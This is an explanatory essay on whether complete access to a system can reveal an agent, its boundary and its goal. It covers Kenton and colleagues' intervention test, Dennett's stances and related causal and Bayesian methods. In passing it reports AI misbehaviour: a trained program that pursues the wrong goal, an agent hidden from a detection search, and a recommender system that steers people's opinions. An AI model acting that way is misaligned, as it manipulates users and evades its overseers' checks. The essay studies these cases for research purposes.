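# Can complete access to a system show whether it contains an agent?

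## The question, and what full access means

An agent is a system that steers outcomes toward a goal. People are the usual example, but biologists, economists and computer scientists also use the word for animals, cells, firms, markets and computer programs. Observers mostly infer agency by watching what a system does. A harder question is whether an observer able to examine and alter every part of a system could tell if it contains an agent, where the agent is and what its goal is.

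John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, posed this question about a bacterium. *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* imagines a complete physical model of an *E. coli* cell, including the function of every gene, the rate of every reaction and the physics of every membrane and motor. The model correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Biologists say that such a cell takes in information, processes it and makes decisions that roughly maximize its fitness in the environment it evolved in. If they are right, a full description of the cell's physics should be enough to work out how the cell models its surroundings and what it wants. Wentworth asks "What equations do we even need to solve?" because, in his view, nobody knows how to do this calculation.

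In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described how *E. coli* climbs a sugar gradient. The cell tracks the sugar concentration over time. While the concentration rises, the cell keeps swimming; when it falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. In his simplified account of the chemistry, the cell keeps its memory of the concentration in phosphate groups on molecules at its surface. Their number stays high while sugar is increasing and low while it is decreasing, and returns to a baseline when the concentration holds steady. This mechanism is enough to bring a tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. A biologist can describe all of it as a small dynamical system with some feedback, and no term in the equations stands for a goal or for a belief about where the sugar is. Wentworth knew of no method for getting from the equations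 to a description in terms of goals and beliefs.

Wentworth raises the same puzzle about financial markets, a fully mapped human brain and a trained neural network. Each case assumes that there is something to extract. A commenter on the post, ricraz, disputed this, arguing that it is misleadingly loose to say that a cell "approximates" Bayesian reasoning or utility maximization. Wentworth's own work on markets gives the objection some support. Nobody can make a sure profit from an ideal market, and certain theorems seemed to imply that any system with this property maximizes the expected value of some utility function. He then found a result in economics showing that it need not. Suppose the traders in a market together go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one share for the other depends on the order of the earlier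 trades, because that order affects which traders end up rich. No single utility function over holdings describes such a market, so an observer could not find one even with a record of every trade.

### What full access supplies

Full access to a system means being able to read every variable, set any variable to any value, and rerun the system from any state. Software comes close to permitting this, unlike living cells. Rerunning lets an observer save a state, change one variable, and run both versions forward. If the system is deterministic, every later difference between the runs comes from that one change. If it is random, the observer has to replay the same random numbers or average over many runs.

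The observer needs a definition of "agent" and a choice of variables, and full access provides neither. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that a causal model already assumes a specified procedure for measuring and setting each of its variables. For example, an observer can calculate sugar concentration from a list of molecular positions only after deciding to count sugar molecules per unit of volume. That decision is part of the observer's frame, which consists of the variables, boundary and level of description chosen before any test begins.

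Limited computing power is a separate problem, because someone can know every fact about a system and still be unable to work out what follows from those facts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives the example of the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code although perfect play remains computationally infeasible. Similarly, the equations of physics are short, but using them to work out exactly how a collection of molecules will behave is intractable. Wentworth's thought experiment removes this difficulty by assuming a model that already predicts everything, but the definition is still missing.

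### Four questions that come apart

*Defining agents*, a short statement of research problems from the group Dovetail, calls for a formal criterion for determining whether a system contains an agent, where that agent is, and what other properties it has. It helps to divide this problem into four questions: whether there is an agent, where its boundary is, what its goal is, and how capable it is.

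Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Alex Flint, for instance, defined an optimising system as a part of the world that reliably ends up in one of a few target states. A cell in a dish of sugar water might well qualify, but Kenton and colleagues observe that the definition does not determine which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment.

Textbook models avoid the boundary problem by fixing the boundary in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings and has no well-defined input and output channels. *E. coli* is in Emmy's position. Its membrane looks like a natural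 boundary, but an observer could also draw the boundary around one signalling circuit or around the whole colony.

Different goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time, so someone can be right that a system has a goal and wrong about which one. The cell might be seeking sugar, growth, or whatever triggers its sensors, and only unusual conditions would distinguish these, such as a chemical that triggered the sensors without feeding the cell. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was normally at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway.

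Most definitions of intelligence measure capability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition among the closest to a consensus. In the formal version, the environment sends the agent observations and numerical rewards, and the agent's score in that environment is the total reward it can expect. The "agent" is any rule that turns a history of these signals into a next action. Legg and Hutter explicitly allow a program that prints the digits of the square root of *e*. It would presumably score badly, but it gets a score, because the definition takes the agent, its channels and its goal as given. The definition therefore answers the question about capability but assumes answers to the other three.

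Detecting agency is therefore a different task from detecting intelligence, though researchers disagree about how the two relate. Bengio and colleagues call a system agentic only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world, which they treat as separate matters of degree. They propose building a machine that reasons well about the world but prefers no outcome over another, which would make it intelligent but not agentic. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and holds that intelligence also requires a system to learn, monitor its own learning and adapt. It classifies current AI systems as having agency but not intelligence.

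One of Hafez and colleagues' conditions for agency is H(A | S) > 0, meaning that some uncertainty about the action A remains once the internal state S is known. An observer with full access could count every internal variable of a deterministic program as part of S. No uncertainty would then remain, and the program would fail the condition, however purposeful its behaviour. If the observer left some variables out, the same program might pass. Wentworth doubts that anyone can settle the concept of agency on its own. He told AXRP that researchers will have to work out agency, intelligence, optimization and world models together, much as Newton had to get force, mass and acceleration right at once.

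Researchers often test definitions of agency on the same three examples. A rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, so it reduces the flow of water as well as any purpose-built plug. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature by switching a heater on and off, as its designers intended. A mouse chooses between two directions, one of which usually leads to cheese. All three reliably produce an outcome, and a definition of agency has to specify which differences between them matter.

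### Observation and intervention

Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Low readings therefore precede storms, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes in its own version of the case. The example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, is a standard warning against inferring causes from regularities.

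The difference has a simple numerical form. Suppose the pressure drops on a fraction p of days, and that the barometer reads low and a storm follows on exactly those days. Then

P(storm | reading is low) = 1, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = p.

The notation do(X = x) marks an intervention, which sets X to x from outside. The days with a low barometer reading are the days when the pressure fell. Forcing the reading low breaks the link between pressure and needle but does not change the pressure, so storms are as frequent as usual. If the probability p of a storm is one in ten, the observer's confidence in a storm should be 100 per cent after seeing a low reading and 10 per cent after causing one. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for any perfect common cause.

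A record of the mouse can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the mouse always goes to the side with the cheese. The cheese may draw it, or the floor may slope and the experimenter may always have put the cheese at the lower end. Watching the original arrangement for longer can't distinguish these explanations, but moving the cheese without changing the slope would. Kenton and colleagues use interventions to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

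### Dennett's three stances

Interventions establish what depends on what. Whether to describe those dependencies as the pursuit of a goal is a separate question, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) he distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, the observer works from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the parts function as intended and follows the program. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the machine as a rational agent that has information about the board and aims to win, and works out its best move. Predicting the computer's moves physically would work in principle, but Dennett called it "a pointless and herculean labor". A human opponent does better to ask what a good player would do.

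The obvious worry is that this makes everything an agent. Dennett raised it himself in *True Believers* (1981), using the lectern in front of him as an example. One could say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believes it is already there. From this one can correctly predict that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already. By contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do.

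The word "practical" seems to make agency depend on the observer's limitations. Dennett answered this with a story, adapted from Robert Nozick, that is close to a thought experiment about full access. Martians arrive who can predict human affairs particle by particle, down to the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialing to order 500 shares of General Motors. According to Dennett, they would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. An observer who can set variables as well as read them could confirm that pattern by substituting one movement for another. But to design the experiment, the observer must already have grouped those movements as ways of placing the same order, and nothing in a table of particle positions marks that grouping.

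On Dennett's account, whether a system is an agent depends partly on whether it is useful to describe it as one, but the description is not arbitrary. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. By 1981 he was stressing that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. He also accepted that two rival sets of beliefs and desires might fit a system about equally well, with nothing further to decide between them. Simple devices allow the most rival interpretations. A thermostat's control mechanism, wired to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so an observer can't tell that its target is a temperature without also examining what it is attached to. As a system gains more ways of sensing and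 acting, fewer interpretations fit.

### Disguised agents and open boxes

Stuart Armstrong's *Detecting agents and subagents* considers what happens if someone deliberately hides an agent from the observer. Armstrong writes that agents need not be divided into sensors, actuators and a utility function, and that hiding one in the movements of the solar system or the traffic of the internet would be "easy to do and hard to detect". It would also be "very hard to define what you would be looking for". He doesn't construct such an agent, so the claim that hiding one is easy rests on intuition. The point about definition needs less support, because a search that recognizes agents by their usual layout will miss one with a different layout, even if it covers every variable.

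Armstrong's fallback is to look for importance, by asking which part of a slice of space and time would be most valuable to know about or change. He makes this precise by imagining a resource-gathering agent that reads the whole slice but can pass only a limited amount of information to an active copy of itself. The information it chooses to pass on is the most important, and would almost certainly include a powerful rival. A rival could try to spoil the test by basing its behaviour on a scrambled function of the position of every atom in the solar system, which would make every atom important. Armstrong replies that the atoms would lose that importance in a hypothetical world without the rival, and that this difference would reveal it. One commenter objected that the method really defines powerful things. This seems right, since an asteroid heading for Earth would score very high and a bacterium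 very low. Armstrong concedes that the method does not exactly identify agents, but is reassured that anything it picks out by mistake must matter a great deal.

Wentworth is more hopeful about what an observer can learn by examining a system's internals. He took ricraz to be arguing that nobody can observe what a system would have done in other circumstances, and that its preferences therefore remain unknown unless they are very simple. For example, a system that moves in a circle may be failing to reach some destination, or it may prefer travelling in circles. Wentworth replied that the argument "treats the agent as a black box". An observer with access to the internals can examine what the system computes with its internal notion of travelling in circles. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) supports his view that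 behavioural evidence is weak, since circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could, and systems that behave alike can differ greatly inside.

The reply works if the observer can identify which variables in the system stand for travelling in circles, before checking what the system does with them. Wentworth has no equations for this step, even in the *E. coli* example, where full access to the system's internals is assumed.

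## A test by intervention: does the system adapt when its actions have different effects?

An observer can apply Kenton and colleagues' definition by changing what a system's actions do and seeing whether its policy changes too, without having to find anything inside the system that stands for a goal. The idea is that an agent acts for reasons. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe, by contrast, would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

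### Two kinds of variable

Kenton and colleagues base the test on structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. Ordinary models treat these equations as fixed, but a mechanized model pairs each variable with a mechanism variable, whose value determines which equation applies. The original variables, called object-level variables, describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse turns and where it ends up. The mechanism variables describe facts that hold across occasions, such as how slippery the floor is and what rule the mouse follows when it turns.

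Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not respond to one another. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Decision rules are an exception, because anyone who follows a rule for its effects will change the rule when those effects change. A mechanized model represents this response as an arrow from one mechanism to another, and the test for agency is a search for a particular kind of arrow between mechanisms.

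Setting a mechanism is different from setting an object-level variable. Suppose a mouse repeats a trial many times and can learn only from earlier trials. Pushing it into the left-hand square in one trial sets an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Making the floor slippery in every trial sets a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about and adjust to. To measure the mouse's own rule, the experimenter watches a long run of trials after its learning has settled, though an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

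### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares of ice and sets off left or right. With probability p it ends up in the square it chose, and otherwise it slips into the opposite one. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q and in the left-hand square otherwise. The model has three object-level variables: the direction D, the final position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

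The example sets p = 0.75 and q = 0.9. A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. So

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

P(cheese | left) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30.

The advantage of going right simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here and changes sign whenever p or q crosses one half. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time and going left 70 per cent. The effect is the same if the experimenter instead makes the ice so slippery that p = 0.25. The mouse should then set off to the left, because it will probably slide to the right. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is better again.

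A mouse that learns about these changes and wants the cheese will reverse direction in the first two cases. Its decision rule responds to both the ice and the placing of the cheese, so the experimenter draws an arrow from each to the rule. These arrows show that the mouse adapts, but not whether it cares about where it ends up, about the cheese, or about both.

### Telling ends from means

To settle this, the experimenter cuts links in the chain from action to outcome. Kenton and colleagues call the tool a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For the cheese, an intervention ũ on the mechanism Ũ is structural if

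P(U | X, do(Ũ = ũ)) = P(U | do(Ũ = ũ)).

For example, the experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. This applies in every trial, so the mouse can learn it. Going left and going right now each bring cheese half the time, however icy it is. Changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 gives the mouse no reason to change its rule, so the arrow from the ice to the rule disappears. It disappears because this mouse went to the right-hand square only to get cheese. A mouse that liked the square for its own sake would have kept compensating for the slips.

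The result is different for the cheese. Nothing in the model is downstream of it, so there are no effects to cut, and the mouse still responds to changes in q. The experimenter must also check that the mouse responds because its choice makes a difference. One way is to tilt the ice so that the mouse slides to the right whichever way it sets off. Neither direction is then better for any value of q, so the mouse's decision rule should no longer change with q.

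This last check rules out some systems that only look like agents. If the switch that controls a toy mouse's direction were wired to the device that places the cheese, the toy would reverse whenever the cheese moved, as the real mouse does. But it would also reverse on the tilted ice, where reversing achieves nothing.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it remains when the variable at its tail no longer affects anything downstream, but disappears when the variable at its head no longer affects anything downstream. The arrow from the cheese to the decision rule is terminal, while the arrow from the ice is not.

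### From experiments to a map of agents

Two algorithms set out this procedure step by step. For every pair of variables, including mechanisms, Algorithm 1 varies one while holding everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from it to the other if the other changes. It then repeats the experiments with the relevant links cut to find out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables.

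Algorithm 2 needs no further experiments. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow points to the variable's mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, if a terminal arrow starts from the mechanism. It labels all other variables chance. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the algorithm labels direction a decision, cheese a utility and position chance. For three variables in a causal chain, with no mechanism responding to any other, it finds no agent.

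When it works, the procedure shows that there is an agent, which variable it controls and what its goal is, but not how capable it is. It can also reveal a goal that an ordinary causal diagram doesn't show, as Kenton and colleagues demonstrate with a system that recommends content to people. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions wouldn't increase its reward. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, which in turn change the system's policy. A chain of arrows then runs from how people change their minds to how the system chooses content. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

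They worked out all their examples, including this one, by reasoning about what an ideal agent would do, not by experimenting on a running system.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 concerns a system of ordinary variables and one or more agents. If the system satisfies five assumptions, running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 recovers every decision, every utility and the agent each belongs to. Full access helps with only some of the assumptions.

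| Assumption | What full access provides |
|---|---|
| The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way | Nearly everything needed, at least in software |
| Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with the policy that maximizes its expected utility | No guarantee: this presupposes a rational agent that knows about the change |
| An agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way | Some help: replaying the same random numbers removes random switching, but the agent may still have inconsistent habits |
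| Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to | No guarantee: the experimenter has no independent way to recognize a decision |
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's | No guarantee: checking this requires knowing who the agents are |

The most important assumption is that the agent is rational and informed. If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse never finds out, the mouse keeps going right and no arrow appears, just as with a system that contains no agent. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret. With full access, the experimenter could write the cheese's new position directly into the mouse's memory, but would first have to know how the memory represents that position, and Wentworth had no equations for that step. Alternatively, the experimenter could run more trials, which helps only if the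 system learns from them.

Kenton and colleagues also describe two cases where the procedure fails because agents do not fall into separate groups. In one, a person and a robot work toward the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Because they share a utility, Algorithm 2 merges them into a single agent. In the other, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's payoff, and the first agent's payoff depends on what the second does. The first agent could still do well by adopting a rule that induces the second to cooperate, much as people do with promises and threats. The theorem's assumptions exclude such strategies, and the algorithm labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables, so it can miss a strategic agent even when the experimenter controls every variable.

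### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

People pass the test easily because an experimenter can tell them what has changed, but the rock fails. Kenton and colleagues count this as an advantage over definitions based on how compactly a goal summarizes behaviour. Those definitions depend only on what a system actually does, and the rock may count as an agent under them.

If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent.

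Kenton and colleagues extend this reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Suppose such a program trains on the mouse's task with q = 0.9, learns to go right, and then stops learning. If the cheese moves to the left, the frozen policy keeps going right and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Training it again in the changed world would produce a policy that goes left, so the training process passes the test even though the policies it produces generally do not.

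Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The thermostat gives this view some support. It suits its room because somebody adjusted the design until it did, and studying the designers would help predict next year's model. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, extended the point to biology in a discussion below the forum post presenting the work. Ryan Carey, who had written with Everitt about incentives in causal diagrams, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as the thermostat does from its designers. *E. coli* probably belongs in the same group. If sugar became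 poisonous, a single cell would presumably keep swimming toward it, although its distant descendants might not.

The drawback is that the verdict no longer depends only on the object. A plug that somebody made to fit a pipe passes the test when taken together with its maker, but a rock of exactly the same size and composition fails. Even a complete examination of the two objects would not reveal the difference, because it lies in their histories. To apply the test in this form, an experimenter needs to rerun both the system and the process that produced it. The developers of a neural network could do that by training it again, but nobody can rerun the evolution of a bacterium.

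The test also gives awkward results for systems that have finished learning. A chess program that no longer learns can still meet every move with a strong reply. If an experimenter changed the rules so that delivering checkmate lost the game, a network that picks moves by trained habit would keep delivering checkmate and fail the test, while a program that reads the rules from a file and searches ahead would adapt at once and pass. This difference is real and worth detecting, but both programs steer the ordinary game toward a win, and a human opponent would have equally good reason to treat either one as an agent.

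Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from the process that made them. He thought humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. He called these thoughts half-developed.

### Systems that adapt within a single run

A policy can still adapt when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are frozen. Suppose a trained network steers a simulated mouse toward cheese that the mouse can see. With p = 0.75, this succeeds three times in four. If p drops to 0.25, heading for the cheese succeeds one time in four, and heading away from it would succeed three times in four. A network that reacts only to what it currently sees will keep heading for the cheese. One that also has a memory of recent trials could detect that the mouse keeps sliding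 the wrong way and reverse direction.

Whether this second network passes depends on what the experimenter counts as its decision rule. It fails if the rule is its weights, which never respond to the ice, but passes if the rule is whatever pattern it is following after twenty trials, with its memory included. The definition gives no reason to prefer either choice. The experimenter also has to decide how long to wait for a response, which can change the verdict, because hardly anything adapts within a fraction of a second and even a reflex adapts over evolutionary time.

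Language models are the most important case, because they learn from the text of a conversation while their weights stay fixed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and distinguishes levels of adaptation. On its scale, the thermostat doesn't adapt, a language model adapts to its context without changing its parameters, an advanced robotic gripper updates its parameters after success or failure, and a human can reflect on how to learn and switch strategy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom helped write the original definition, also treat language models as systems that adapt in a later forum post. They use four levels taken from Dennett, which are adaptation by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others, and put language models at the top level because people can teach them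 things in a prompt. The verdict on frozen policies is therefore a weak guide to current AI systems. To test a language model, an experimenter would have to change what its actions do during a conversation or a task, give it a chance to detect the change, and see whether it acts differently.

### Who decides what counts as a mechanism?

Carey's main objection was that a physical system doesn't come with its variables sorted into mechanisms and object-level variables, though the test works well once somebody has sorted them. To apply the definition, an observer has to know what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of how actions affect the world. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition "serves to crystallise how hard it is to identify agents". In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues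 (2024) similarly criticise the need to label variables by hand.

A stronger version of the objection is that a mechanism may be no more than the modeller's invention if nobody can set it, or observe it except through the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since they require a clear procedure for measuring and setting mechanisms, as they do for other variables. Full access removes much of this difficulty for software, because an experimenter can overwrite the code that places the cheese or the weights that choose a direction. But the experimenter still has to decide which parts of the system to treat as mechanisms.

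In reply to Carey, Everitt pointed to an appendix of the paper that derives mechanisms from ordinary variables. Its example is a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. In round 2 its rule for picking depends on which machine it chose in round 1 and what that machine paid. The derivation has two steps:

- Drop round 1's choice and payout from the model. The way machines paid in round 1 used to affect the round 2 rule through those two events, and now has a direct arrow to it.
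- Merge the two rounds, so that each mechanism appears once. Setting a merged mechanism means setting it in both rounds, and observing it means observing it in round 2.

The resulting mechanized model has a terminal arrow from the payouts to the rule for picking a machine, and Algorithm 2 correctly labels the choice of machine a decision and the payout a utility. No one had to decide by intuition what counts as a mechanism. But the derivation relies on a process that repeats in separate, similar rounds, with learning only between them. A cell's activity isn't divided into rounds, and a person may change plans immediately after a single slip. In such systems, the experimenter has to impose the division between slow rules and fast events.

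Everitt also argued that the practicality of the experiments matters less than it seems, because the work's main value is conceptual. In his view, knowing that an experiment could in principle detect an agent clarifies what people mean by the word, even if nobody can run the experiment. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it makes the work less useful for detecting agents. The published claim has also become more careful. The 2022 abstract described an algorithm for discovering agents from empirical data, while the abstract of the journal version, reprinted by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The dependence on chosen variables is a central theme of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025).

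### Degrees of agency

Algorithm 1 draws an arrow whenever a mechanism responds, however weakly. A mouse that adapts after five trials and one that needs five thousand therefore get the same graph. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object in their 2024 paper that the algorithm only separates agents from non-agents, and they propose a numerical measure of goal-directedness based on a system's behaviour.

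Their forum post keeps the idea of adaptation and suggests ways to grade it. An experimenter could record how quickly a system adapts and how much of its performance it recovers. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse's success rate drops from 70 to 30 per cent. If the rate returns to 70, the mouse has adapted fully, and if it settles at 50, the mouse has recovered half the loss. The experimenter could also count how many kinds of change in the environment the system can adapt to, and how many different goals it will pursue when someone changes what it is rewarded for. These measures would distinguish many systems that the original test puts in the same category. The post does not combine them into a single score, and it leaves a unified formal account to future work.

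### Agents made of agents

Another objection is that the test does not allow for agents inside larger agents. Kenton and colleagues ran into this problem with actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, scores each action by how much reward it predicts the action will bring, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest score. Their algorithms find two agents, an actor whose goal is high scores from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate predictions. Neither has reward as its goal, although the system as a whole plainly pursues it. This happens because Algorithm 1 varies one thing while holding everything else fixed. When the critic's scores are fixed, changing the effects of actions on the world does not change what the actor does.

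Kenton and colleagues noted that a coarser diagram, with a single agent that maximizes reward, also describes the actor-critic system accurately, but they gave no general account of when such a simplification is legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a simple model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if the two predict the same outcomes at the coarser level whenever an experimenter makes matching changes to the mechanisms of both. They prove that the one-agent diagram meets this standard and that the single agent always responds in the way that maximizes expected reward.

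If a system's utility is constant, every policy is equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimizing it. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that a coarse variable standing for a group of detailed variables can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the group's mechanisms responds to any other mechanism. The theorem assumes that every coarse setting corresponds to some detailed one and that the coarse model keeps different values of the variable's inputs distinct. Their definition tests whether one variable's mechanism responds rationally, and they leave a fuller theory of when collective agents emerge to later work.

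To test the idea when the match is only approximate, they simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, each country voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, computed the new outcome, and checked whether a model that treats each country as a single agent could predict it. Two voting systems made the countries behave much like agents. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, in which voters pay for the losses their votes impose on others, the error was 95.0 per cent lower than that of a baseline that ignored the change in preferences. When the median vote decided, it was 88.6 per cent lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the error was 9.3 per cent higher than the baseline's. The simulation measures how closely a group behaves like an agent, which the original test does not, though it does so in a deliberately simple setting. It also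 shows that an observer can correctly describe the same system as 1,000 agents or as five, so experiments cannot settle the number of agents until the observer has chosen a level of description.

### Treating intention as an intervention

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, keep the causal model free of agents and represent the agent as a special kind of intervention. They argue against making an intention a variable in the model. An arrow from an effect back to the action that someone took to bring it about makes the graph circular, as if effects came before their causes. It also turns the agent into one more mechanism, so the model no longer distinguishes a system left alone from one that somebody is acting on. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, accept circular arrows between mechanisms.

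Compagno and Zennaro's main example is a heated room. In their causal model, the weather and the heater both affect the temperature, but no arrow connects the weather to the heater. Yet in four observations, the heater is on every time the weather is bad and off the one time it is good. Either the model is missing an arrow or somebody is operating the heater. To represent the second possibility, they make two copies of the model with the same background conditions, one for what would have happened if nobody had intervened and one for what did happen. In an intentional intervention, the agent sets the heater to a value that depends on the temperature in the copy without the intervention, rather than to a fixed value. Here, the agent turns the heater on because the room would otherwise have been cold.

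The same construction separates intended effects from side effects. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. If people smoke more or less when an experimenter alters the pleasure, but not when the experimenter alters the damage, they smoke for the pleasure. Kenton and colleagues separate the cheese from the mouse's position in a similar way.

Compagno and Zennaro tested the heater example on simulated data. They set the weather and the heater by independent coin flips, drew 10,000 samples and confirmed that the two were unrelated. They then added an agent that turns the heater on if the room would have been cold and off if it would not, and a statistical link between weather and heater appeared. Without the agent, the room is cold when the weather is bad and the heater happens to be off, which is one time in four. The agent warms the room in those cases, but it also turns the heater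 off when the weather is bad and the heater would have been on, so the room is still cold one time in four. The link therefore shows that the agent follows a rule that depends on what would have happened, but not that the rule makes the room cold less often. Compagno and Zennaro say explicitly that the rule need not be optimal or rational.

The method assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure and acts before the weather or other conditions change. Even if both assumptions hold, a missing link does not prove there is no agent. Someone who sets the heater at random creates no link between the heater and the weather, although the heater might be on more often than usual. Someone whose actions produce exactly what would have happened anyway leaves no trace. Compagno and Zennaro compare this to lowering an arm at the speed at which an anaesthetized arm would fall.

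A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but it would also produce the link between weather and heater that Compagno and Zennaro's method treats as a sign of an agent. The method can't distinguish a thermostat from a person at the switch because it leaves whatever operates the heater out of the model. An observer with full access could add it. Once the model includes the thermostat's sensor, or the person's eyes and brain, the weather affects the heater through an ordinary chain of causes, and no unexplained link remains to suggest an agent.

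## What the complete record of behaviour can show

Given enough time, an observer who can rerun a system from any state can record how it responds to every possible sequence of inputs. This record leaves out what happens inside the system, but it shows what the system would have done in any other circumstances. For a mouse, it would list which way the mouse sets off for each position of the cheese and each history of earlier trials. If agency depends only on behaviour, the record should be enough to show whether the mouse is an agent and what it wants.

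### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn two of Dennett's stances into competing predictions. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best actions for reaching it. The observer gives the two groups of hypotheses equal probability at the start and updates by Bayes' rule:

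P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent hypotheses assigned to the actions the system took. M_d is the same average for the device hypotheses.

Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device requires a huge list of weights, so "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

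Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, which allows more than 10^14 rules. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each group of hypotheses assigned to each of five paths, so a lower number means a better prediction.

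| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

On the direct path, the agent hypotheses do better by a factor of e^6.85, or about 940. They also do better on the inefficient path, because that balloon is hard to reach at all.

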